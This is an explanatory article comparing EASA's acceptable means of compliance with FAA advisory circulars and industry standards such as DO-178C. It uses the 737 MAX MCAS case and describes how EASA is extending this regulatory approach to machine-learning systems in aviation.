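# Acceptable means of compliance in aviation regulation as a model for AI rules

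## How acceptable means of compliance work in European aviation

Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) are non-binding methods that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes for meeting the EU's binding aviation safety rules. An airline, airport or flight school that follows the published method gets a presumption of compliance, which means the authority overseeing it must accept that it meets the rule. It may use a different method, but it must then prove that this method also meets the rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration does something similar through its advisory circulars. EASA has begun to extend the approach to machine learning.

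Crew rosters illustrate the problem that AMC address. EU law requires airlines to publish duty rosters far enough ahead for crew members to plan adequate rest. This rule is goal-based, meaning that it states the result and leaves the method open. An airline cannot tell from the rule alone whether ten days' notice is enough, and inspectors in two countries might disagree. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by writing a number of days into the law, but an airline that protected rest in some other good way would then break the law, and correcting a badly chosen number would take a new legal act. In rules about equipment, a fixed method also goes out of date as the equipment changes.

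European aviation law sets goals in binding rules and leaves the specific numbers to non-binding texts. The main statute is *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), which EASA calls the Basic Regulation. Under Article 4(1)(e), the Commission, EASA and the member states must, where possible, write requirements around objectives and allow "different means of achieving compliance". Article 4(1)(g) adds a preference for non-binding measures where possible. EASA justifies this approach in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* on the grounds that aviation has become too complex, and offers too many technical choices, for binding rules alone.

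### The levels of text

| Text | Who adopts it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Implementing rules | European Commission | Binding |
| Certification specifications (CS) | EASA | Non-binding in general, but binding on an applicant once EASA includes them in the requirements for a particular product |
| Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) | EASA | Non-binding, with a presumption of compliance |
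| Guidance material (GM) | EASA | Non-binding, with no presumption |

Article 76(3) of the Basic Regulation empowers EASA to issue certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material in its own name. The agency also drafts the technical content of the Commission's implementing rules, and under Article 75(2)(b) the Commission may not change that content without first coordinating with EASA.

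Certification specifications are mostly technical requirements for products such as aircraft and engines. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) describe ways to meet a rule. Guidance material (GM) helps readers understand a rule or an AMC, and *Controls in the case of the EU civil aviation safety rules* (Mustert and Scholten, 2020) classes it as purely a recommendation. EASA also issues certification memoranda, which give guidance on particular subjects, but warns readers not to mistake them for formally adopted AMC or GM (EASA, 2023). The distinction matters because the presumption of compliance applies to AMC, not to EASA's other advice.

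### How EASA makes an AMC

Article 115 sets the minimum procedure. EASA must draw on the expertise of national aviation authorities, consult the member states and interested parties, reply to the consultation in writing and publish the finished text. Where necessary, it brings in industry experts or standardisation bodies.

Mustert and Scholten describe the fuller procedure that EASA's management board adopted in 2015. It starts with a five-year rulemaking programme, and any person or organisation may propose a new rule or an amendment. For each project, the executive director publishes terms of reference, and EASA assesses the likely costs and the safety and environmental benefits. EASA then publishes the draft in a notice of proposed amendment, and anyone with an interest has three months to comment. EASA staff or a drafting group review the comments with experts who took no direct part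 in the drafting, and EASA publishes its responses. If a project has negligible impact or affects only a few parties, the director may drop the impact assessment or the public notice and discuss the draft with those parties alone. EASA published an average of 21 notices of proposed amendment a year between 2004 and 2019.

EASA has since revised the procedure, but it is broadly the same. *NPA 2024-04 (A)* (2024), for example, put changes to the AMC and GM on aircraft design and production out for public comment, under terms of reference from February 2023. The procedure ends with a decision by the executive director, and EASA prints the number of that decision under the title of each AMC. Neither the Parliament nor the Council votes on the text, so an AMC should be quicker to change than the rule it applies to.

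### What the presumption does

The presumption places a duty only on the authority. According to EASA, the legislator wanted legal certainty and uniform application, so it committed competent authorities to recognise a firm that follows an AMC as complying with the law. (The competent authority is usually the national aviation authority, and in some cases EASA itself.) EASA adds in its FAQ that the authority will do so without any further demonstration from the firm. An inspector may still check whether an airline publishes its rosters as early as the AMC recommends. If the airline does, the inspector is not allowed to decide that the AMC's interval is too short.

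A firm that takes another route loses this protection and bears the full burden of proof. EASA calls such a route an alternative means of compliance (AltMoC). The term covers both a substitute for an existing AMC and a new method where EASA has adopted no AMC.

National authorities cannot create AMC. They may publish other methods, but these count as AltMoC and bind only the authority that issued or approved them. An authority cannot require a firm to use its national method instead of EASA's, so the presumption also protects airlines against national additions to European rules. The Commission's implementing rules set out the details, which for air operations are in ORO.GEN.120 for operators and ARO.GEN.120 for authorities.

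### A worked alternative: crew rosters

The roster rule is point ORO.FTL.110(a) of the air operations regulation. Under the corresponding AMC, airlines should publish rosters 14 days in advance. EASA has confirmed that an airline may publish them later if it shows that it still meets the rule.

At least one airline has used this option. Transport Malta's *Alternative Means of Compliance (EASA IRs AltMoCs)* records an approved AltMoC to this AMC. The entry includes the rule, the AMC and the subject, but not the notice period, presumably shorter, that the airline adopted instead of the 14 days.

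The airline has to justify a change before making it. CAA Poland's *Alternative Means of Compliance*, which describes the same EU procedure, lists two documents: a description of any changes to manuals or procedures, and an assessment showing that the airline would still meet the implementing rules. Finland's authority, Traficom, also asks for a documented risk analysis concluding that the alternative is at least as safe as the existing approved methods. For rosters, the natural evidence on fatigue would be how often the airline changes a roster after publishing it and whether crews manage to plan their sleep around the shorter notice.

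The airline then waits for approval. Under *Annex II Authority Requirements for Air Operations* (2017), the authority analyses the documents and, if it thinks it necessary, inspects the airline. If it finds that the alternative complies with the implementing rules, it must tell the applicant without undue delay and amend the airline's certificate where applicable. It must also tell EASA what the alternative contains, send it copies of all relevant documents, and inform the other member states. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2012/016/R* (2012) recommends that the notice to other states identify the AMC and the rule concerned, down to the subparagraph.

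EASA approves an alternative means of compliance only when it is the competent authority. Otherwise, it reviews the notification after the national authority has approved the alternative. According to CAA Poland, EASA may publish a positive assessment, or recommend that the national authority assess the alternative further or revoke it immediately.

A second airline that wants the same rosters must apply for its own approval, even in Malta. EASA doesn't argue for this rule at length, but there are good reasons for it. The evidence concerns one airline's operation, and a notice period that is harmless at a carrier with a stable timetable could exhaust crews at one that rewrites its rosters every week. The public also hasn't been consulted on the alternative. If EASA thinks an AltMoC deserves general use, it can propose it as an AMC through ordinary rulemaking, so that other interested parties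 can comment before it gains the presumption of compliance.

The total number of alternatives is hard to establish. EASA publishes a list of those that authorities have notified, but warns that it depends on their reports and may be incomplete. On their national lists, Transport Malta records 11 approvals and CAA Poland records 20, of which nine are in force and 11 have expired. The expired ones all concerned training or emergency exercises at airports and ran out between July 2020 and September 2023, so the pandemic probably explains many of them. The nine in force are more varied and include one on emergency vehicle lighting that follows national requirements and another on weighing aircraft. One Polish entry has the EASA reference Alt/23/0077. If EASA numbers its notifications in sequence, it received at least 77 in 2023.

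The practice is also spreading beyond airlines and airports. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Guidelines for ATM/ANS service providers* (2026) cover proposals from providers of air traffic management and navigation services.

### Aircraft certification

For aircraft design, by contrast, EASA is itself the authority, and it deals with each design separately. Under Article 11 of the Basic Regulation, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, for which it must demonstrate that the design complies with the certification basis. This is the set of requirements that EASA establishes for that design and notifies to the applicant under Article 77(1).

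EASA starts from the published certification specifications. If they lack adequate safety standards for the product, it prescribes special conditions in a document called a certification review item. EASA (2019) notes that it usually sets up these items for an individual product and project, but also uses some generic ones. If a design cannot meet the intent of a specification, EASA may accept mitigating factors, provided the design still achieves the safety objective. The certification material uses the phrase "alternative means of compliance" in this context too, and EASA warns readers in *21.B.70 Certification specifications* not to confuse it with AMC.

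An airline with an unusual roster has to argue only about how it shows compliance, because the rule is the same for everyone. If a manufacturer has an unusual design, EASA may also have to settle the requirements that the design must meet.

### How voluntary AMC are

Legally, an AMC adds no obligation, but several legal scholars doubt that this is so in practice. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, cites Paul Craig, a scholar of EU administrative law, who observed that industry regards EASA's certification specifications as binding although they lack the force of law. Simoncini argues that the technical detail of EU agencies' non-binding texts discourages deviation, and that a firm or authority that deviates often has to justify itself. Mustert and Scholten likewise conclude that AMC may have the value of law in practice.

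Even small departures from an AMC can require approval. By EASA's criteria, adding a field to an AMC form or reordering the chapters of an operations manual can create an alternative means of compliance (AltMoC). Legally, an AltMoC has to meet the rule, but Traficom asks for safety equal to that of the existing approved methods, and Mustert and Scholten also describe the test as equivalence to the AMC. An airline judged that way has to match the AMC even if something less would satisfy the rule.

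EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2012/018/R* (2012), which contains AMC for commercial air transport, runs to 330 pages. CAA Poland lists six alternatives in force under that part of the rules. Such a small number fits the view that firms treat AMC as law, but it fits equally well with the possibility that most AMC are sensible and few airlines want anything else.

Defenders of the system can reply that firms may still propose alternatives to the AMC. National lists show that authorities do approve them, including some on matters as serious as flight data recorders. Authorities have to judge a proposal against the rule, so they cannot lawfully reject it just because it departs from the AMC. The value of this freedom probably depends on the firm. A large airline with its own safety analysts can produce a risk assessment without much trouble, while a small operator may decide that following the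 AMC is cheaper than arguing for an alternative.

Whether firms can in practice use an alternative to an AMC also affects EASA's legal position, because EU law limits the powers that an agency may hold. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice allowed the delegation only of "clearly defined executive powers", subject to supervision and judicial review, and ruled out wide discretion that amounts to making policy. In *Romano* (1981), it held that an administrative commission could not adopt acts with the force of law. Simoncini argues that the EU has respected these rulings in form but eroded them in practice, through non-binding texts that are hard to ignore. An earlier article, *The Erosion of the Meroni Doctrine*, used EASA's rulemaking as its case study. If firms had no workable alternative to an AMC, it would look much like the legislation that *Romano* ruled out.

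The Court has since relaxed these limits, though not very clearly. In a 2014 case on short selling, it let the EU's securities markets agency exercise some discretion, because legislation limited that discretion with objective criteria and courts could review it. In 2024, in litigation over the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, it treated an agency's decision as preparatory to the Commission's endorsement, so investors could not challenge it separately. Simoncini finds two models of accountability in these rulings and no settled way of choosing between them. EASA adopts AMC without Commission endorsement, so AMC are closer to the 2014 model.

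A firm that objects to an AMC has few direct remedies. Article 108 of the Basic Regulation lists the decisions a firm can appeal to EASA's Board of Appeal, and the list does not include measures under Article 76(3), such as AMC. Article 114 allows challenges before the Court of Justice only against acts "intended to produce legal effects". Mustert and Scholten think AMC should qualify because AMC add to the legislation when they form part of an aircraft's certification basis, but note that the EU courts have been reluctant to find such an intention in soft law.

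Indirect legal challenges look more promising. In 2021 the Court of Justice reviewed the validity of non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority after a national court referred the question, and it could perhaps review an AMC in the same way. An airline can also contest its authority's refusal of an AltMoC in the national courts, and argue there about what the rule itself requires.

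## FAA advisory circulars and the industry standards they recognise

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes advisory circulars (ACs). In its order on the circular system, the FAA (2015) describes their content as methods, procedures and practices that its Administrator accepts for complying with regulations and grant requirements.

The order also prescribes wording for every circular that explains a regulation. The circular must state that it is not mandatory and that it describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying. Another sentence requires firms that choose the method to follow it "in all important respects". This stops a manufacturer from following only the cheaper steps of a method and claiming the FAA's endorsement. A manufacturer that omits something important is in effect proposing its own method and has to defend it.

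The office that writes a circular posts the draft for comment, and the FAA's lawyers usually review it. The lawyers also train authors to avoid creating new legal requirements by accident. The order discourages staff from issuing a circular with every new regulation. If the public has questions about a draft regulation, staff should make the regulation itself clearer.

### Legal status

In US administrative law, circulars are guidance. An agency that wants to bind the public normally has to propose a rule and take comments on it. It can issue guidance without that procedure, but guidance can't create new obligations.

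The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation and follows its rules on guidance. The current rules, in the department's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), took effect on 27 May 2026 and restored procedures that the department had repealed in 2021. They apply to guidance issued from that date, and their definition of guidance expressly includes circulars. Each guidance document must state prominently that it lacks the force of law and that firms may comply in more than one way. Where appropriate, it must also describe several ways to comply. The department added this last requirement after a commenter argued that a choice of methods would make it more obvious that guidance is voluntary.

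In enforcement cases, the department's lawyers may not use a firm's failure to follow guidance as proof that it broke the law. Anyone may petition for the withdrawal or amendment of a guidance document, and the agency should answer within 90 days. The department requires public comment only on "significant" guidance, such as a document likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year. The comment period must last at least 30 days, about a third of what EASA normally allows.

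A circular also gives a firm less protection than an AMC, which the authority must accept. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on aircraft systems, the agency reserves the right to demand more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not achieve compliance. A manufacturer that follows a circular can therefore reasonably expect approval, but has no presumption in its favour. This lets an official act as soon as they notice a gap in the method, but leaves the manufacturer with less certainty.

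In practice, the pressure to conform may be similar. The Department of Transportation requires its agencies to estimate the cost of guidance because firms may change their practices to follow it, even though it is not binding. European scholars make a similar point about AMC.

### From the safety rule to the evidence: flight software

The FAA's rule on the safety of airliner systems (14 CFR 25.1309) requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. The rule states the probability limits in words, and the FAA's advisory circular on the rule gives numbers for them. "Extremely improbable", for example, corresponds to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, and meeting them may not be enough to show compliance.

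Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from tests and service records. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in its requirements, design or code. Developers can look for these mistakes by testing, but the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can identify all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is evidence that the developer followed a disciplined process that minimises mistakes. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the process must be.

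The method for software is in a second FAA circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), numbered AC 20-115D. It recognises an industry standard, DO-178C, as an acceptable means of compliance. The standard sets objectives for the development process, describes activities that would meet them and lists the evidence a developer should produce. The number of objectives depends on the software's level. The totals in the last column come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, and the failure categories and probabilities come from the FAA's circular on system safety.

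| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
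| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E | 0 |

If a software error in a cockpit system could cause a hazardous failure, the safety assessment assigns the software to Level B, and the developer has to satisfy 69 objectives. One is that tests execute every statement in the code. The developer first writes a plan for meeting the objectives, then carries out the work, keeps records and sends the FAA the documents that the standard specifies. It must make the remaining records available on request. It does not have to calculate the probability that the software contains a mistake.

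Two non-profit bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote the standard. They set up a joint committee in 2004 and published the text as DO-178C in December 2011 and as ED-12C in January 2012. The FAA and EASA then endorsed it. According to Aviation Today (2017), the two agencies worked with industry for two years and held a joint public consultation before issuing their 2017 texts, AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D.

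The developer produces the evidence and the certification authority checks it, though not always closely. If the FAA decides not to take part in the standard's liaison process, the developer can treat that process's objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required documents.

The FAA and EASA texts differ on alternative means of compliance. Under EASA's AMC 20-115D (2017), an applicant may use another method only if it meets the relevant requirements, provides software safety equivalent to that of the AMC, and EASA approves it for each product. The FAA circular's opening statement that other means exist includes no equivalence test.

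AC 20-115D lets a developer with a sound record under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, keep using its established processes for new software if it meets several conditions. These include having no known deficiencies in those processes and having already used them for certified software at the same level or a higher one. The FAA also recognises supplements that RTCA and EUROCAE have written for newer programming techniques. The supplements cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about code), but not machine learning.

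### Small aeroplanes: a rule that requires an accepted method

The FAA went further with small aeroplanes in 2017, when a rewritten part 23 of its regulations came into force, replacing much of the old prescriptive text with goals. Under section 23.2010, a manufacturer must use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which may be a consensus standard (one that an industry committee has agreed). The manufacturer can still propose its own method, but it cannot rely on the regulation alone for the technical details, so the accepted methods matter more than they did under the old text.

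Many of the standards come from a committee on general aviation aircraft at ASTM International, a standards organisation. One of them, F3309, sets out a simplified way to assess the safety of systems in small aircraft. ASTM first approved it in 2018, and the March 2024 edition replaced one from 2021 (ASTM, 2024). The FAA's corresponding circular for airliners, AC 25.1309-1A, did not change from June 1988 to August 2024. This suggests that a standards committee can update a method faster than the FAA revises a circular, though F3309 is only one standard. The FAA also has to accept a new edition before manufacturers can rely on it, and frequent revision isn't evidence that aeroplanes have become safer or cheaper to certify.

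By 2024, the 1988 circular had been central to an inquiry into two fatal crashes, but that year's edition of F3309 still listed it among its references.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in March 2019. Together, the accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

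Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. If either of two sensors showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes.

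According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

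Boeing told the NTSB that it had based these assumptions on FAA guidance. AC 25-7C, the agency's guide to flight testing, did assume that "the pilot will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces". AC 25.1309-1A also allowed manufacturers to justify assuming an appropriate response, partly by showing that the controls and warnings minimised crew errors.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots on the two accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Neither did the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who faced the same fault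 but eventually cut off the electric trim and landed safely.

Software assurance methods would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. The NTSB's account indicates that MCAS activated in the conditions for which Boeing had designed it. DO-178C mainly helps a developer show that software meets its requirements. The mistake was in the safety assessment, which comes earlier and determines the software level.

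The NTSB faulted the guidance for allowing assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The FAA had known of a related weakness since at least 2002, when a joint study with industry found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The study called for better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond.

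A mistake in a shared method can spread to all the firms and authorities that use it. Boeing used the same assumptions in flight-control assessments for all its models, and the NTSB was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar ones. One of its seven recommendations asked the FAA to require the other manufacturers of US-certified airliners to re-examine their assessments. Another asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, including EASA, because regulators often harmonise their guidance.

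Boeing was also at fault in how it used the guidance. It had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany the failure, although the rule then in force required the analysis to consider the crew's warning cues. The NTSB still described Boeing's safety assessments in general as consistent with the 1988 circular, which suggests the circular was too vague on this point to reveal the omission.

### Delegation and disclosure

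The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA set up with aviation regulators from other countries, conducted a second inquiry. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel reviewing the Max's certification found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did this work. It also concluded that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's proposed certification activities properly. The panel thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design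 (Insurance Journal, 2019).

These failures could have undermined any method, because officials who don't understand a system cannot judge whether an assumption about it is reasonable. But correcting them would not have been enough, since a well-informed FAA specialist could have applied the existing guidance and still accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

### What the FAA has changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA carried out one of the Act's instructions in August 2024 by replacing the 1988 circular with AC 25.1309-1B. The new circular emphasises clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

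If a design depends on the crew acting, the manufacturer should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists as appropriate. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer should work out the consequences and decide what to change in the task or the system.

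Manufacturers can assume in their analysis that the crew will successfully complete the necessary actions if the warnings are recognisable and the actions don't cause an excessive workload. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error, so the circular still depends on expert judgement about how people will behave in an emergency, with simulator or flight tests to confirm it in complex cases.

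The FAA amended 25.1309 itself in the same month, but mainly for other reasons. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is largely about latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur and can become dangerous when combined with a second failure. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria for them in May 2010, and EASA adopted its version in January 2020. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the amendment addresses, all made between 1999 and 2014. The list includes none of the seven from the 2019 report on the MAX, so the amendment is not evidence that the FAA has acted on those.

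Industry has meanwhile worked on the missing method. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the human-factors recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own, on subjects including assumptions about crews and pilots' response times. GAMA (2024) then published a procedure for predicting crew errors, in which the manufacturer defines its assumptions, analyses the crew's tasks and identifies mistakes the crew might make. If the FAA recognised such a procedure in a circular, it would reach manufacturers the way DO-178C did.

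## How EASA is extending the method to AI

EASA has published concept papers on machine learning that set objectives for developers and, for some of those objectives, describe methods it expects to accept. In November 2025, it proposed formal specifications based on this work, but it does not yet have acceptable means of compliance for machine learning.

### Why existing software assurance does not fit

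DO-178C, the industry standard for flight software, assumes that engineers can trace the code back to written requirements. A neural network gets much of its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples closely enough. Engineers cannot usually trace an individual weight to a requirement. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" used to develop it.

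DO-178C requires checking that tests of more critical software execute every statement in the code, but this check also loses its value for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. One test can therefore achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will behave on other inputs.

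A network can also fail without any mistake in its code. If its training images show only dry runways, for example, it may not recognise one covered in snow.

### The concept papers

EASA published Issue 01 of its AI concept paper in December 2021, covering systems that assist people. Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and added systems that work with people as a team. The 283-page Issue 02 numbers its objectives by subject, using prefixes such as DM for data management and LM for the learning process. "Where practicable", EASA also gives an anticipated means of compliance, a method it suggests before any formal AMC exists.

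| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Check the quality of the data and its fit with the conditions of use |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model against them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the developer relies on it as evidence |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on new data |
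| LM-06 | Show that converting the trained model for use on the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour |

EASA also classifies AI systems by how they share work with people.

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
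| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a recent cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty but leaves the decision to the pilot. That would probably put it at Level 1. The 737 MAX accidents showed that keeping a pilot in charge does not by itself make a system safe. EASA accepts that a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects developers to address training, alerts and how a person can override the system. Users also need explanations of the AI's outputs that they can act on in time.

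Tables in Issue 02 scale the objectives to risk, so a developer has to show more when a failure could do more harm. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA initially excludes machine learning components at Levels A and B, the most critical levels. It also accepts only offline supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service.

This limit works only if the safety assessment is right. Boeing rated MCAS "major," which corresponds to Level C. If a manufacturer underrated a neural network in the same way, the limit would not keep the network off the aircraft.

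### Learning assurance

EASA's main addition to software assurance is learning assurance. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

The developer follows what EASA calls a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the learning. The developer writes requirements for the model, collects and checks the data, trains the model and tests it on data kept separate from the training. The developer then converts the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, checks that the converted version behaves like the trained one, and tests the whole system against the original requirements.

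An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the AI to work. Without a defined ODD, nobody could judge whether the data covered enough of those conditions or whether a test was relevant.

### A worked case: finding the runway

Issue 02 applies the objectives to several use cases. One is a visual landing guidance system, studied by EASA and the company Daedalean, that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. EASA says the guidelines were only partially applied in its use cases, so the study is a demonstration and not a precedent for approval. It still illustrates what three of the objectives would require.

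**Representative data.** The operational design domain (ODD) for a landing system would include the angle and distance of the approach, the light, the weather and the type of runway. The developer has to show that its images cover these conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes a method that EASA suggests, in which the developer divides the domain into cells, then checks how much data each cell contains and how stable the model is there.

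This works well when there are few conditions to combine. Dividing three conditions into ten ranges each gives 1,000 cells. Eight conditions give 100 million, most of which would probably contain no images. The developer could discard impossible combinations, such as a high sun at midnight, but would still have to justify its treatment of the rest. The same paper calls evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle for complex domains. The method also cannot reveal a condition the developer forgot to include, such as dirt on the lens.

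Under LM-04, the developer must quantify how well the model will generalise to images it has never seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual evidence as a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, including measures of the model's complexity. For large neural networks, bounds based on complexity are often too loose to be useful.

Testing can give a simpler bound, but it takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 300,000 independent test images, with no errors, to be 95% confident that the network errs on fewer than one image in 100,000. Successive frames from one approach are so similar that thousands of them amount to far fewer independent tests. The result also holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will capture in service, so a gap in the data undermines this objective too.

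An error on one image does not necessarily make the whole system fail, because other software can compare successive images and reject an odd result. But glare or snow can cause the network to make errors on every image in an approach, so the developer cannot assume that this filtering will work.

An AI system should be robust, meaning that small changes in the input, such as camera noise, do not cause large changes in the output. The developer can test for this but, as with conventional software, cannot test every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes research into mathematical proof as an alternative. Researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system.

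Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft, so engineers can state precisely what the output should be. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which images show a runway. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the output, but that is much weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft will land safely in all permitted weather.

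Another approach is to monitor the network in flight and withhold its guidance when an image looks unlike its training data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examined this monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft. Monitoring makes the system less dependent on the network, but the developer also has to show that the monitor works.

### What the MLEAP project added

EASA knew that meeting its objectives would require better methods. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. EASA said the project aimed to identify "concrete means of compliance" with key learning assurance objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE carried it out with the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis.

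The project covered the same three subjects: representative data, generalisation and robustness. For data, the final report offers a grid for selecting methods, along with tools the researchers tested. The consortium also proposed a generic development process that puts EASA's W-shape into practice. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first findings went into Issue 02, and the final report will support the agency's rulemaking.

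A choice of methods is useful progress but not yet an AMC, because the developer and EASA still have to agree on what result is good enough. Papers published two years after the project ended still describe complete coverage of the domain as an unsolved problem.

### What the papers mean legally

EASA warns that Issue 02 is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. An anticipated means of compliance therefore carries no presumption of compliance, and a developer who does everything EASA suggests may still have to persuade it that the result is safe.

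Although the papers are not binding, EASA may refer to them in the certification review items for an individual design. An objective from a paper could then become a condition of getting that product approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA had already done this for several manufacturers and suppliers, and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

### From concept paper to formal rules

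EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications (DS), which are technical specifications that EASA issues itself, and attaches AMC and GM to them. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

Generalisation is one example of how the three kinds of text would work together. A specification could require the developer to quantify how the model will perform on new data. The AMC could describe a statistical test that EASA accepts, and the GM could explain what generalisation means and why the test data must be independent. A developer that ran the test properly would be presumed to comply, but could use a different test if it justified the choice.

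The proposal is general and does not yet adapt the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, leaves that to later subtasks. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend. These cover areas from aircraft design to airports and include the air operations regulation, which contains the roster rule.

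EASA initially gave the public three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but the consultation did not close until March 2026. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, was still collecting its members' views in late February. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* welcomed the proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across aviation. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026.

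The technical work has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) notes that the human user may not be present in some of the operations covered.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

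EASA's timetable also depends on the EU AI Act. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy, but most of its provisions do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation so that these requirements must be "taken into account" in new rules on AI safety components. Article 2 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 further amends the Basic Regulation in the same terms.

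The developer of a landing system would therefore still seek approval from EASA under aviation law. The phrase "taken into account" also lets lawmakers adapt the requirements to aviation, although it is unclear how far they could depart from them.

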